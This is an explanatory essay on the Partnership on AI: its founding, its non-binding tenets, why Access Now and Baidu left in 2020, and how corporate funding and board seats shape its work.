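# Access Now's and Baidu's 2020 departures from the Partnership on AI, and the limits of its influence over member companies

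## What is the Partnership on AI, and what does it ask of its members?

The Partnership on AI is a US nonprofit through which technology companies, advocacy groups, universities and other bodies try to agree on good practice in artificial intelligence. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and it has since grown to about 140 members, which it calls partners. It publishes research and recommendations and holds meetings, but it has no regulatory power. In 2020 two partners left: Access Now, a digital rights group, and Baidu, the Chinese search company. Their exits raise the question of how far a voluntary organisation can change what its member companies do.

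### Founding and growth

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and the Google-owned AI laboratory DeepMind announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society on 28 September 2016. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind became its co-chairs. In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) described a forum for open discussion of AI's benefits and difficulties, which would also work out best practices on the field's harder ethical questions. Guruduth Banavar, then an IBM vice-president, told NPR in an interview that WGBH (2016) republished that the companies planned to publish and perhaps sponsor some research, but that the group was above all a place for the industry to talk.

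The founders also had defensive reasons. Horvitz complained of an "echo chamber of anxiety" about AI, and Statt noted in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* that government regulation was a looming possibility. Fortune (2016) reported that the group did not intend to lobby governments. When journalists asked whether the companies meant to govern the field themselves, Suleyman and Horvitz said the group was in no way a regulator, and Suleyman added that its members were there to learn from one another.

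The founders never offered to police anyone, so it would be unfair to fault the Partnership for not doing so. But Suleyman also wrote, on the same day, of building new models of accountability, and the founders did not explain how that accountability would work.

Apple had been in talks at the launch and joined on 27 January 2017, as Vanian (2017) reported in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*. The Partnership now counts Apple among its founders. Six people from outside the founding companies joined the board at the same time, including Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), according to the announcement that MacDailyNews reprinted in *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017).

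The larger change came on 16 May 2017, when the Partnership on AI announced twenty-two new partners. Eight were companies, including Intel, Salesforce and Sony. The other fourteen were nonprofit or public bodies. Some of these were research institutes, such as the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Others were civil society groups, meaning non-governmental, non-commercial organisations that act for a public cause. They included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for rights online, and Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses by governments and others. This intake made the Partnership a clear example of a multistakeholder body, in which companies, civil society groups and others jointly discuss or set norms.

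The largest technology companies had started the Partnership, but nonprofits joined too. Data & Society (2017), a research institute in the May intake, explained that it believed in engagement and grounded research amid the utopian dreams and dystopian fears surrounding AI. In Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* (2017), the journalist Benjamin Romano wondered how much influence the nonprofits would have over best practices that could conflict with the companies' business interests.

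The Partnership grew quickly after that. Terah Lyons, its first executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that it had more than fifty members (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). Baidu joined in October 2018. By the end of 2019 the Partnership had over a hundred partners in thirteen countries, according to its *Letter from the Founding Executive Director* (2020).

Thirteen more organisations joined in 2025, according to the Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. Another five joined in spring 2026: the law firm DLA Piper, the engineering consortium MLCommons, the Open Library Foundation, the Windfall Trust and ELLIS Alicante (2026), a Spanish research foundation. The Partnership's *Our Partners* page gave a total of 142 partners in June 2026.

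The 2025 annual report still lists all the founding companies, with Facebook now under the name Meta, as well as OpenAI and the ACLU. Access Now and Baidu are missing, as are the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch, the two best-known rights groups of the 2017 intake. The list also lacks Anthropic and xAI, two frontier developers, meaning companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A practice would therefore not cover the whole industry even if every partner followed it fully.

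### What the Partnership produces

The Partnership describes itself on its *About Us* page as neither a trade group nor an advocacy organisation. A small staff does the daily work, and partners contribute expertise. Its output consists of meetings and publications. In 2019 the staff ran twenty-five workshops and brought more than two hundred people to London for a two-day gathering of all partners. The publications cover subjects including visa rules for AI researchers, faked video, and the documentation that developers should keep about their systems. In 2025 the Partnership published three reports on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human supervision.

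Two years after the Partnership launched, none of its working groups had published any research, according to The Verge's *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018). Its first research report, published in April 2019, was about software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant is safe to release before trial.

The process starts with a working group. Partners choose which groups to join, and at that time each group had two co-chairs, one from a company and one from a nonprofit. Staff did much of the writing for the 2019 *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, with particular input from the group on fairness, transparency and accountability. Between thirty and forty partner organisations suggested changes or wrote passages. The Partnership then published the report as its own and warned readers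 not to take it as the view of any specific member. The board approves the general research strategy but does not decide what a given project concludes.

When VentureBeat asked which thirty or forty organisations had contributed directly, Alice Xiang, a researcher at the Partnership, declined to name them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company argued for a recommendation, opposed it, or never read the draft. This confidentiality has a reasonable justification, since people may speak more freely and concede more when nobody will quote them. Eckersley recalled on his homepage that the group behind the report never agreed on whether courts should use such software at all, but did agree on a set of requirements for it. Requiring every member to sign the final text might have prevented the group from producing one.

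The Partnership has sometimes been more open about contributors. In October 2023 it released *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a set of recommendations for companies that train large general-purpose models, and invited public comment until the following January. More than forty institutions had taken part, and Maginative's *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment* named IBM, Google, Microsoft and Meta among them. The guidelines still carried the disclaimer that they did not represent the view of any individual participant, so readers could not tell whether Google, for example, accepted any of the recommendations.

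This guidance is also an example of a voluntary norm, a practice that a company may adopt or drop without breaking any rule or facing a legal penalty. It contains twenty-two guidelines. On the Partnership's website, a developer selects the kind of model it is building and how it plans to release it, and receives a list of suggested practices. The list is longer for more capable models and wider releases. One guideline is to let outside researchers test a model for dangerous uses before release. Another is to disclose plans for testing and risk management before developing the model.

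### The eight tenets

Advice on particular subjects is one thing. The Partnership also has a general creed, which the founders published at the launch and which BetaNews reprinted in *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*. Its eight points, set out in the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, are the nearest thing to a promise that members make. Members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them. In shortened form, they are:

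1. to seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible;
2. to educate the public, listen to it and answer its questions;
3. to support open research and discussion about what AI means for ethics, society, the economy and the law;
4. to hold that AI research must engage with, and be accountable to, a broad range of stakeholders;
5. to involve the business community, so that the Partnership understands its concerns;
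6. to maximise the benefits of AI and address its problems, in five ways that include protecting privacy and keeping systems robust and secure;
7. to make the operation of AI systems understandable to people;
8. to build cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers.

It is hard to say what would breach most of these commitments, because a company that "strives" or "seeks" to do something has kept its word as long as it can point to some effort. The last part of the sixth tenet is more specific, committing members to oppose the development and use of AI that "would violate international conventions or human rights". Human rights are backed by treaties and case law, so an outsider could at least argue that a given product violated them.

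On the day of the launch, Statt noted that the human rights clause appeared to cover automated weapons and surveillance, but that it was unclear how the coalition would compel members to avoid defence contracts or AI for policing. A company can sell a surveillance system and sincerely maintain that it violates nobody's rights, even if critics disagree. The Partnership names no person or committee to settle such disputes, and it does not list the technologies that members should oppose. It is also unclear what "opposing" requires of a company whose own product is in dispute. It could mean withdrawing the product, or only making a statement about misuse by others.

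### What membership obliges a partner to do

Organisations apply to join, and the board must approve each application. Companies then pay the Partnership on AI every year. Its *Transparency and Governance* page classes the payment as a charitable contribution, while its *Frequently Asked Questions* call it membership dues. These corporate payments made up 53% of revenue in the Partnership's accounts for 2025. Partners may attend meetings, sit on steering committees, comment on drafts and try out recommendations in their own organisations. The Partnership presents these as ways of taking part, with no required minimum.

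In its public accounts of its tenets, governance and membership, the Partnership describes no audit to check whether members live up to the tenets and no duty for members to report evidence that they do. It also describes no sanction for a member that falls short and no procedure for expelling one. The Verge wrote in 2018 that joining required no legally binding promises.

By contrast, Crossref, a membership body that registers permanent identifiers for scholarly publications, has a section on suspension and expulsion in its bylaws. The Partnership's bylaws may well give its board some way to remove a partner too. But the Partnership does not mention such a power when it explains membership, or tie it to the tenets, so the power, if it exists, would probably have little influence on a company deciding whether to launch a product.

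Some partners choose to report on themselves. Eighteen organisations that support the Partnership's recommended practices for synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered) have submitted case studies of how they apply them. These studies go further than a statement of principle because outsiders can compare them with what the organisations do. But these organisations chose to back one particular framework, and a company can be a partner in good standing without reporting on its own conduct.

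The Partnership's tenets and guidance are therefore far from binding norms. A company that tires of them can stop paying its dues and leave, whereas breaching a binding norm carries a sanction that a company cannot escape by leaving an organization. Under European data protection law, for example, a regulator can fine a company for misusing personal data even if the company resigns from its trade association.

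A group without binding norms may still have leverage, which is the ability to make a company do what it would not otherwise have done. A large customer, for example, can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier repairs a security flaw, without relying on any law. If a company adopts a recommendation it had already planned to follow, that does not count as leverage. A civil society partner has no contract to withhold, but it can argue over the wording of a draft or resign in public.

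## Why did Access Now join the Partnership, and why did it resign a year later?

Access Now publicly resigned from the Partnership on 13 October 2020, seventeen months after joining. It had joined hoping to change how technology companies behave, but wrote in its resignation letter that it had seen no such change. The letter is short and offers little evidence. Judging the letter depends partly on what Access Now had expected and whether the Partnership had promised it.

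### What Access Now hoped for

Access Now has worked on data protection, privacy and digital security since 2009. According to its *Partnerships, affiliations, and accreditations*, the group runs a 24-hour security helpline for civil society groups and holds special consultative status at the United Nations. In 2018 it worked with Amnesty International on the Toronto Declaration, which applies existing human rights law to machine learning. It therefore approached AI in legal terms, as a matter of people's rights and the duties of governments and companies to respect them.

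*New Partners To Strengthen Global Community of Practice* (2019) announced on 15 May that Access Now and eight other organisations had joined the Partnership on AI. In its statement on joining, Access Now said it wanted to help establish evidence-based policies and best practices, and "to create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It promised research, recommendations that partners could use in their daily work, and advocacy for enforcement. It also warned that ethics alone was "not sufficient" as a policy tool and that binding safeguards had to accompany it.

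That warning drew on recent experience in Brussels. Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's European policy manager, sat on an expert group that had just written voluntary AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. In April 2019, Access Now complained in *Laying down the law on AI* that the Commission had given business representatives a majority of the group's seats and civil society only a few. The Partnership may have looked like an improvement. Lyons had told Congress that the Partnership's board gave companies and nonprofits equal representation, and Access Now called a balanced mix of the two essential in its joining statement.

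The Partnership's founders had designed it to meet some of these hopes. Its website lists four goals, which are to develop best practices, improve public understanding, provide a platform for discussion, and encourage socially beneficial uses of AI. Access Now's wish to work on best practices matches the first. The Partnership also intended to influence companies. Lyons testified in 2018 that it aspired to shape "practices, norms, expectations, and behavior", and the *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) describes working with partners to put the Partnership's findings into practice inside their organisations.

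The Partnership never offered enforcement, and none of the four goals involves it. The Partnership also did not lobby, so Access Now could not expect its help in getting safeguards into law.

### The claims in the resignation letter

VentureBeat reported that Access Now had "resigned in protest", but that was the journalist's phrase. In its letter, Access Now wrote that it had not taken the decision lightly, had enjoyed meeting the other members and had learned from them, and it wished the Partnership well. Still, if Access Now had only wanted to save staff time, it could have left quietly. It published the letter as a press release, which put some pressure on the Partnership despite the polite wording.

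Access Now made four complaints in the letter, and each needs to be tested separately. It did not mention funding or accuse companies of dictating the Partnership's research, so an argument that company money corrupted the Partnership needs other evidence.

Access Now wrote that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society to play", without giving a figure or an incident. Membership figures suggest the opposite. The Partnership listed fifty nonprofits and twenty-three companies in 2019, and fifty-two nonprofits and seventeen companies in 2020, with three media organisations now in a separate category. But "nonprofit" is a broad category, which in 2019 included Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, as well as Amnesty International.

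An organisation can also lose its say while remaining a member. A month before Access Now joined, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, itself a member, noted strong civil society participation in the Partnership's working groups on fairness (*Governance with teeth*, 2019). Any partner could opt into those groups. The Partnership also came to use steering committees, which its *How We Work* describes as small groups of invited partners and other experts. If invitations replaced open entry while Access Now was a member, Access Now's complaint would make sense, though it did not say whether it had sought a seat and failed to get one. Some campaigners did have seats, including a co-director of the workers' group United for Respect, who praised the steering committee on AI and the economy in the Partnership's 2020 report. Invitation lists from 2018 to 2020, or a record of whose comments changed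 the drafts, would do much to settle the matter. It would also help to know what became of the support programme that Lyons promised civil society groups in her testimony, where she acknowledged that their work for the Partnership was often unpaid.

Access Now's most serious complaint was that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This carries some weight because it comes from an insider, but Access Now named no company, product or decision. It could also have missed changes that companies made privately. To confirm the claim, a researcher would need to compare what companies did before and after the Partnership advised them, and estimate what they would have done without that advice.

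Another member, ARTICLE 19, had already concluded that Facebook's efforts on ethical AI, including its role as a founder of the Partnership, had "no demonstrable bearing on its practices". It cited research showing that Facebook delivered advertisements in ways that discriminated by race and gender. That is more specific than anything in Access Now's letter, but the timing weakens it as evidence against the Partnership, which published its first research report in the same month and had so far made hardly any recommendations for Facebook to follow. ARTICLE 19 also cited an experiment by McNamara and colleagues in which telling software engineers to consider a professional code of ethics had no observed effect on their work. Nobody appears to have run a similar test on the Partnership's guidance, although one would be feasible.

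Access Now's complaint about consultation is easier to check. It wrote that the Partnership had not led companies to respond to civil society or consult it "on a systematic basis", which would require a regular procedure. A company might send partners a description of a planned product, collect their objections and reply in writing before launch. Workshops and occasional calls would not meet that standard. Access Now gave no examples here either, but naming a single company with such a procedure would have been a good answer to the letter, and Lyons did not name one when VentureBeat asked for her response.

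Finally, Access Now wrote that "radically differing views" among members had produced outputs that were no use for its own priorities. Access Now is the best judge of what serves its priorities, and it did not claim that the outputs were bad. It is less clear whether disagreement among members caused the problem. Finding out would require comparing early drafts with published versions to see which demands were removed and at whose request. The obvious case to check is facial recognition, which Access Now wanted governments to ban and on which the Partnership took no position.

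### Impact assessments and red lines

That last complaint reflects a difference of method. Access Now wrote that it supported human rights impact assessments and red lines "rather than an ethics, risk-based, or sandboxing approach". It did not explain these terms in the letter, but it had been arguing about them with the European Commission for over a year.

In a human rights impact assessment, the organisation that wants to build or use an AI system must show that the system does not violate human rights. Access Now's *Trust and excellence*, written in June 2020, called on the EU to require these assessments for all AI applications in the public and private sectors. In February 2021, Access Now explained in *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* that independent experts and regulators would examine a system before its release and periodically during its use. *Attention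 EU regulators*, a post by Chander and Jakubowska for Access Now and the network European Digital Rights, added that the results should be public and that the people affected should be able to contest them.

A red line is a use of a technology that the law should ban rather than manage. Access Now's June 2020 list had eight, including indiscriminate biometric surveillance in public places, predictive policing, general-purpose scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons.

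Under an ethics approach, developers are expected to consider principles such as fairness but usually face no legal penalty for ignoring them. A risk-based approach imposes stricter duties on systems that could do more harm. Under the Commission's 2020 proposal, a system would generally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use carried significant risks. In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company test a product under supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules.

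A shop might install a screen that guesses each customer's gender from their face and chooses advertisements accordingly. The screen would probably have escaped the strictest duties under the Commission's test, because retail advertising does not sound like a high-risk sector. But Access Now pointed out that such software, which most people consider trivial, systematically misclassifies trans people. Under Access Now's own scheme, the shop or its supplier would have to address the misclassification before using the screen. Access Now also objected that a risk-based law would leave companies to weigh people's rights against their own business, with an obvious interest in finding the risk low.

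There is still a good case for grading systems by risk, because regulators have limited staff and fully assessing every spam filter would leave them less time for police databases. Access Now had accepted in an earlier post that "not all uses of AI carry equal risk", and in 2021 it conceded that some form of risk assessment could follow a human rights assessment. For ordinary products, the two sides therefore disagree mainly about who has to prove what, and when.

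They differ much more over red lines, because the dispute there is about whether any safeguard could make a use acceptable. Someone who thinks in terms of risk will ask how to make facial recognition more accurate, or how long the police may keep the images. But ARTICLE 19 warned that a system that recognised every racial group equally well might still disproportionately harm groups that the authorities have historically watched. If the surveillance itself is the harm, better accuracy could make it worse. An organisation that includes both sellers and opponents of facial recognition can fairly easily agree on advice about accuracy, but it is hard to see how it could agree on a ban.

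### A failure or a mismatch?

Access Now knew most of this when it joined. Five weeks earlier it had told the Commission that voluntary guidelines would never be enough, and asked for red lines and enforceable laws. The Partnership had been equally open about its limits. The two organisations were mismatched on bans and binding rules from the start. Access Now came close to admitting this when it wrote that the Partnership's outputs "cannot match or be brought in line with" its positions.

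Joining was still reasonable, because Access Now could push for laws in Brussels while hoping to improve company practice. By autumn 2020 the alternatives had become more attractive, since working groups took up time it could use to campaign for a ban that a city council might soon vote on. In its resignation letter, Access Now cited the pandemic, the protests over racial justice and the growing number of public authorities willing to ban facial recognition, and said it wanted to put its effort where it would have most impact.

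Despite the mismatch, the Partnership should still be judged on company behaviour and consultation, because it had set itself aims in both areas. One of its tenets commits members to the view that AI research should be "accountable to a broad range of stakeholders". If Access Now's account is right, the Partnership had so far failed to meet these aims. The letter alone is not enough to establish that, but the Partnership was much better placed than Access Now to produce evidence either way.

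### How much time was enough?

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that it "takes a lot of time" to change industry practice in meaningful ways, and that a young nonprofit with only two years of programme work behind it would need longer. She said that corporate members had begun to make incremental changes, and she hoped that more of the work would produce results over the following year. She gave a few examples but declined to name some of the companies involved.

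Her arithmetic was about right. The Partnership was four years old when Access Now left, but its working groups were still in their early stages when she described them to Congress in April 2018. It had published its first research report only eighteen months before Access Now left, so Access Now was a member for seventeen of the eighteen months in which companies had any published advice to follow.

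How far Lyons's argument excuses the Partnership depends on the kind of change. It is weak for consulting civil society, which requires no new science. A willing company could have set up a procedure within a few months. The argument is much stronger for work like ABOUT ML, the Partnership's project on the records that developers should keep about their systems. Members first had to agree on what to record, and companies then had to try it on real products, so two or three years seems reasonable. A change of "attitude" has no natural deadline, so it is a poor basis for either a promise or a complaint.

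Lyons's own forecast suggests a fair cut-off of October 2021, five years after the Partnership's founding. By then it should have been able to name several companies, say what each had changed, and explain why the change would not have happened anyway. Its report for 2020, published four months after her reply, contains an "impact" entry for each area of work. The Partnership listed a citation in advice to Congress, a set of principles for labelling manipulated media, several papers and a workshop, but no company that had changed a product or a procedure. It was too early to call her forecast wrong, and Lyons left before it could be tested. The Partnership published a statement on her departure on 16 December 2020, two months after Access Now's letter.

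## Why did Baidu leave, and what did the Partnership lose?

Baidu left the Partnership about four months before Access Now did, and much more quietly. It cited the cost, criticised nobody and hoped to return. Outsiders suspected that the real cause was worsening relations between the United States and China, but the evidence does not settle Baidu's motive. It is clearer that a large company gives up little by leaving, which limits what the Partnership can demand of the companies that stay.

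### Twenty months as a partner

The Partnership on AI (2018) announced on 16 October 2018 that Baidu had become its first member from China. WARC, a marketing information service, pointed out that Baidu was the first Chinese company to join, since the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology was already a member. Baidu ran a search engine, sold cloud services, and developed a voice assistant and self-driving software, so the Partnership's advice might apply to many of its products.

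Ya-Qin Zhang, Baidu's president, said the company wanted to share its insights and learn from its international peers, and that safety, fairness and transparency "should not be an afterthought". Lyons wanted a global membership and said any discussion of AI's future without China was "an incomplete conversation". The Partnership on AI called Baidu's admission the beginning of its "entrance into China" and promised to add more companies and civil society organisations there. Baidu's AI leaders were to join the working groups and contribute to research.

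Neither side promised that Baidu would change a product. The announcement cited Baidu's July 2018 safety report on self-driving cars as a sign of the company's good intentions, but Baidu had written the report before it joined, so the Partnership could not credit it to its own influence. What Baidu's staff did in the working groups is also hard to tell, because the Partnership often does not disclose who contributed to a document.

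### The stated reason and the suspected one

The magazine Wired reported Baidu's departure on 18 June 2020. The education company DeepLearning.AI summarised Wired's story in *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, writing that Baidu had blamed high membership fees and its own financial troubles. Lyons similarly said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and "hopes to be able to resume membership in 2021", according to IndiaAI, an Indian government website.

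In its own, vaguer statement, Baidu said it shared the Partnership's vision and was "in discussions about renewing our membership". The word "renewing" suggests that Baidu had let an annual membership lapse, a much less dramatic step than resigning.

DeepLearning.AI and IndiaAI both attributed the political explanation to experts, but neither named any. IndiaAI, which gave more background, noted that the American government had put several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist over their alleged involvement in human rights abuses and had tightened restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei. The United States had also just joined the Global Partnership on AI, a separate body of governments, partly to counter China.

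This evidence is circumstantial. None of the measures against companies that IndiaAI listed targeted Baidu, and IndiaAI cited no official, document or employee linking them to Baidu's decision. The United States and China were already fighting a tariff war when Baidu joined, so political tension had not stopped it from joining. But relations were considerably worse by June 2020, and a Chinese company might well have hesitated to say publicly that politics had made it leave an American organisation.

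Other companies were also leaving the Partnership. Its member companies fell from twenty-three to seventeen between 2019 and 2020, a net loss of five even if the New York Times had only moved to the separate media category. Only ten of the twenty-three are on the Partnership's 2025 list of partners. Accenture, McKinsey, PayPal, Samsung and SoftBank are among the missing, along with Baidu, and tension between Washington and Beijing is unlikely to explain most of these absences.

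The Partnership does not explain these absences, but some have simple causes, such as the acquisitions of Element AI and Affectiva by other firms. The list may also be incomplete, since it omits Salesforce even though the same report quotes a Salesforce executive praising her work on a Partnership committee. Still, companies evidently drop out fairly often. Baidu's exit was newsworthy because the company is Chinese, but that does not show it left for that reason.

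### What did membership cost?

Neither side gave a figure for the fee, but the Partnership's accounts allow a rough estimate. In January 2020 the Partnership on AI projected revenue of $8.14 million for 2019. If its twenty-three corporate partners had supplied all of that in equal shares, each would have paid about $354,000. For Baidu, that would have been about 0.002% of its 2019 revenue, which DeepLearning.AI put at $15.4 billion.

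That average is almost certainly too high, because foundations also gave money and revenue fell short of the projection. An earlier version of the Partnership on AI's governance page lists the Ford, MacArthur and Sloan foundations among its funders. The Partnership's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023), which covers 2020, gives final 2019 revenue as $6.14 million. Dividing that by twenty-three gives about $267,000 per company, even before subtracting what the foundations gave.

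Baidu could still have paid more than the average, because the donors paid different amounts. The tax return lists fourteen large donors for 2020 without naming them. Seven gave exactly $400,000, which looks like a standard rate for big companies, though some may have been foundations. The largest donor gave $1.1 million, and even that would have been 0.007% of Baidu's revenue. Wired's estimate of a few hundred thousand dollars fits these figures.

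Baidu could clearly afford to stay, but it is quite believable that it left because it thought membership was not worth the fee. Companies cut small expenses in bad years too, and a manager looking for savings would ask what the company was getting for its money, however small the fee was relative to total sales. Baidu's revenue also doesn't show how large a budget the department that paid the fee had.

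Cost and politics could both have contributed to Baidu's departure. If Baidu expected American officials and customers to distrust it anyway, membership in an American forum on AI ethics would have brought it less goodwill for the same fee.

Baidu's later behaviour is only weak evidence of why it left. If money had been the only obstacle, Baidu might have rejoined once its finances improved. It hoped to rejoin in 2021 but is not on the 2025 list. In June 2021 it brought thirty-six Chinese technology companies into an alliance to develop AI applications, according to Table.Media's *Baidu forms AI alliance with DiDi, Huawei and Megvii* (2021). Baidu's chief technology officer chaired the alliance, so the company was willing to put effort into an industry group, at least a domestic one. But Baidu could expect new products from the alliance, whereas the Partnership offered mainly discussion and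 advice, so its choice does not show that politics kept it from rejoining.

### The missing Chinese companies

Baidu's exit left the Partnership without a Chinese company. None appears on the 2025 list, and none was among the five organisations it admitted in spring 2026. By Lyons's standard, the Partnership's discussions have been incomplete since Baidu left.

Several research and policy organisations with Chinese ties do belong to the Partnership. The 2025 list includes the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, which links an American think tank with a university in Beijing. It also includes Digital Asia Hub, a think tank founded in Hong Kong, and the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Concordia AI, which the Partnership describes as a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, joined more recently.

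These members can explain Chinese policy and research to the others. Concordia AI also advises leading AI companies, so it may be able to pass the Partnership's recommendations on to people who build AI systems. But it cannot adopt them on a company's behalf. If the Partnership recommends that developers label AI-generated video, only a company that makes video tools can add the label. Baidu could have chosen to label video from its own tools and told the other partners about any problems it had.

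The Partnership had not built much in China by the time Baidu left. The partners met in Beijing, among many other cities, in 2019. But in January 2020, fifteen months after the Partnership had announced its entrance into China, Baidu was still the only Chinese company on its list of partners, and one search company could not represent the whole Chinese industry. When Baidu left, the Partnership lost a useful contact and a possible way to recruit other Chinese companies.

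### Xinjiang and the price of leaving

Wired also noted that Human Rights Watch had named Baidu in a report on policing in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where the government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. The report, *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, examined a mobile app that police there used to collect personal data and investigate people whom a central computer system had flagged. Researchers took the app apart and studied its source code with help from a German security company.

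They found that the app used a Baidu map function to, among other things, plan the shortest route for police vehicles and officers on foot. Human Rights Watch urged Baidu and other companies to make sure their business did not support the crackdown, and to end any police contracts that contributed to abuses.

Human Rights Watch later corrected what the report said about another company's facial recognition code, which turned out to be inoperable. The finding about Baidu's maps stands, but it is limited. Human Rights Watch traced the app to a firm controlled by a state-owned military contractor and did not accuse Baidu of building it. Developers can often add a commercial map service to an app without involving the map company in its design.

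The finding still gave the Partnership reason to ask Baidu how the police had obtained the map function and whether Baidu could withdraw it, since the Partnership's tenets commit members to oppose AI that would violate human rights. If it did ask, it did not say so in its annual report for 2019, which lists Baidu as a partner and does not mention Xinjiang.

Human Rights Watch, which joined in 2017, is not on that report's list of partners, so it may have left before Baidu, but VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* still described it as a member in October 2020. There is no evidence that its findings led to Baidu's departure, which came more than a year later.

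If the Partnership had told Baidu to stop working with the Xinjiang police or give up its membership, Baidu would almost certainly have left. Ending its work with the police might have angered the Chinese government, whose goodwill a Chinese internet company badly needs. By leaving, Baidu would have lost its place in the working groups and some credit for taking part, but no licence, customers or products, and it would have saved a few hundred thousand dollars.

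More generally, a company will comply with a demand only if leaving would hurt it more than complying, and leaving the Partnership hurts a company very little. By contrast, a bank that left SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments, would struggle to send its customers' money abroad, so it will put up with expensive security rules to stay.

Baidu's exit probably hurt the Partnership more than it hurt Baidu. If member companies paid equal shares, Baidu's payment would have been about 0.002% of its own revenue but more than 4% of the Partnership's. Access Now's exit did not take away any required payment, because the Partnership requires annual contributions only from for-profit partners. Access Now could damage the Partnership's reputation, but only by explaining its objections in public. It complained that the Partnership had too little influence over companies.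 Baidu did not complain that the Partnership had too much, and there is no public sign that the Partnership ever pressed Baidu to do anything.

Leaving would be more awkward for companies like Google and Microsoft than it was for Baidu. Both helped found the Partnership and sit on its board, so journalists would want to know why. If either left over a human rights demand, the publicity could cost it far more than the membership fee. The Partnership might also have more success if it made the same demand of every company at once, because a company that complied would then not fall behind its competitors.

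But a company can avoid much of the embarrassment of leaving, whatever its real reason, if it cites its budget, praises the mission and says it hopes to return, as Baidu did. The Partnership's staff know this, so they have good reason to recommend only what companies are likely to accept, even if no company threatens to leave.

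## Do company money and board seats control the Partnership's work?

Technology companies founded the Partnership, have provided most of its funding, and hold half its board seats. Their role is an obvious explanation for the weakness that Access Now complained of. The public evidence suggests that companies have considerable influence over what the Partnership works on, but it does not show that they dictate its conclusions.

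### The complaint and the safeguards

The complaint is corporate capture, meaning that companies bend rules, research or oversight towards their own interests. In its most persuasive version, nobody has to give an order. Staff know who pays their salaries, and a board with many company employees approves the research strategy and decides who may join. A project that would embarrass a large donor may never start, so there would be no altered draft to find.

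The Partnership has rules meant to keep companies from controlling its work through donations or board seats. According to its governance page, its main corporate donations come without conditions on how it spends them. Its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and from nonprofits. Google and DeepMind share one seat, so Google's parent company does not get two. Directors may not decide what an individual project finds, even when its findings are "not aligned with the profit interests of founding companies".

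Under the last rule, an Apple employee on the board who disliked a draft about privacy would have no formal right to change it. But the rule applies only after a project has begun, and the board has a say in which projects the Partnership starts.

### Who pays

The yearly totals come from tax filings, which the news organisation ProPublica collects in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

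| Year | Revenue ($m) | Spending ($m) | Net assets at year end ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The founding companies initially supported the Partnership with multi-year grants. The Partnership probably recorded some of that money as revenue before needing it, which would help explain the high revenue figures for 2017 and 2018. It then spent more than it took in for five consecutive years, with a total shortfall of about $7.3 million.

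These savings gave the Partnership some independence, even though they came largely from companies. At the end of 2020, shortly after Access Now left, its net assets equalled about seventeen months of spending. Donors had restricted roughly a tenth of that money, but the Partnership could still have risked upsetting several of them. By the end of 2023, its net assets covered only ten months of spending.

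Two annual reports separate corporate money from foundation money, which the filings do not. The Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) says that 80% of revenue came from companies, 14% from philanthropy and 6% from other sources. The companies' contribution would then be about $7.2 million. The report gives the same three percentages for the Partnership's expenses, so one set may be a misprint. The revenue figures are roughly consistent with the tax return, in which rent, interest and other income apart from donations made up about 7% of the total.

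The Partnership on AI reported that companies supplied 53% of its funding in 2025 and philanthropy supplied the rest. If this report and the previous year's are both right, the corporate share fell sharply in a single year. But the 2025 report gives no total, so it is unclear whether companies gave less or foundations gave more. One large grant could account for much of the change.

The Partnership's ties to foundations have grown. Its 2025 list of partners includes eight grant-making bodies that were not on the 2024 list, among them the Ford, MacArthur and Skoll foundations. Two of the eight, Google.org and the MetLife Foundation, are the charitable arms of companies, and the Partnership does not say whether it would count their gifts as corporate or philanthropic. In May 2026 the Partnership on AI (2026) announced $500,000 from Humanity AI, a joint fund set up by philanthropic organisations.

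Foundation money is not new, however. An older version of the Partnership on AI's governance page also names Luminate, Pivotal Ventures and the Knight Foundation as funders. The MacArthur Foundation lists a grant of $800,000 over two and a half years, starting in 2020. That is $320,000 a year, less than the $400,000 that several large donors gave in 2020.

According to the Partnership on AI's 2020 tax return, fourteen large donors, whom it does not name, gave $7.05 million, or 97% of all gifts.

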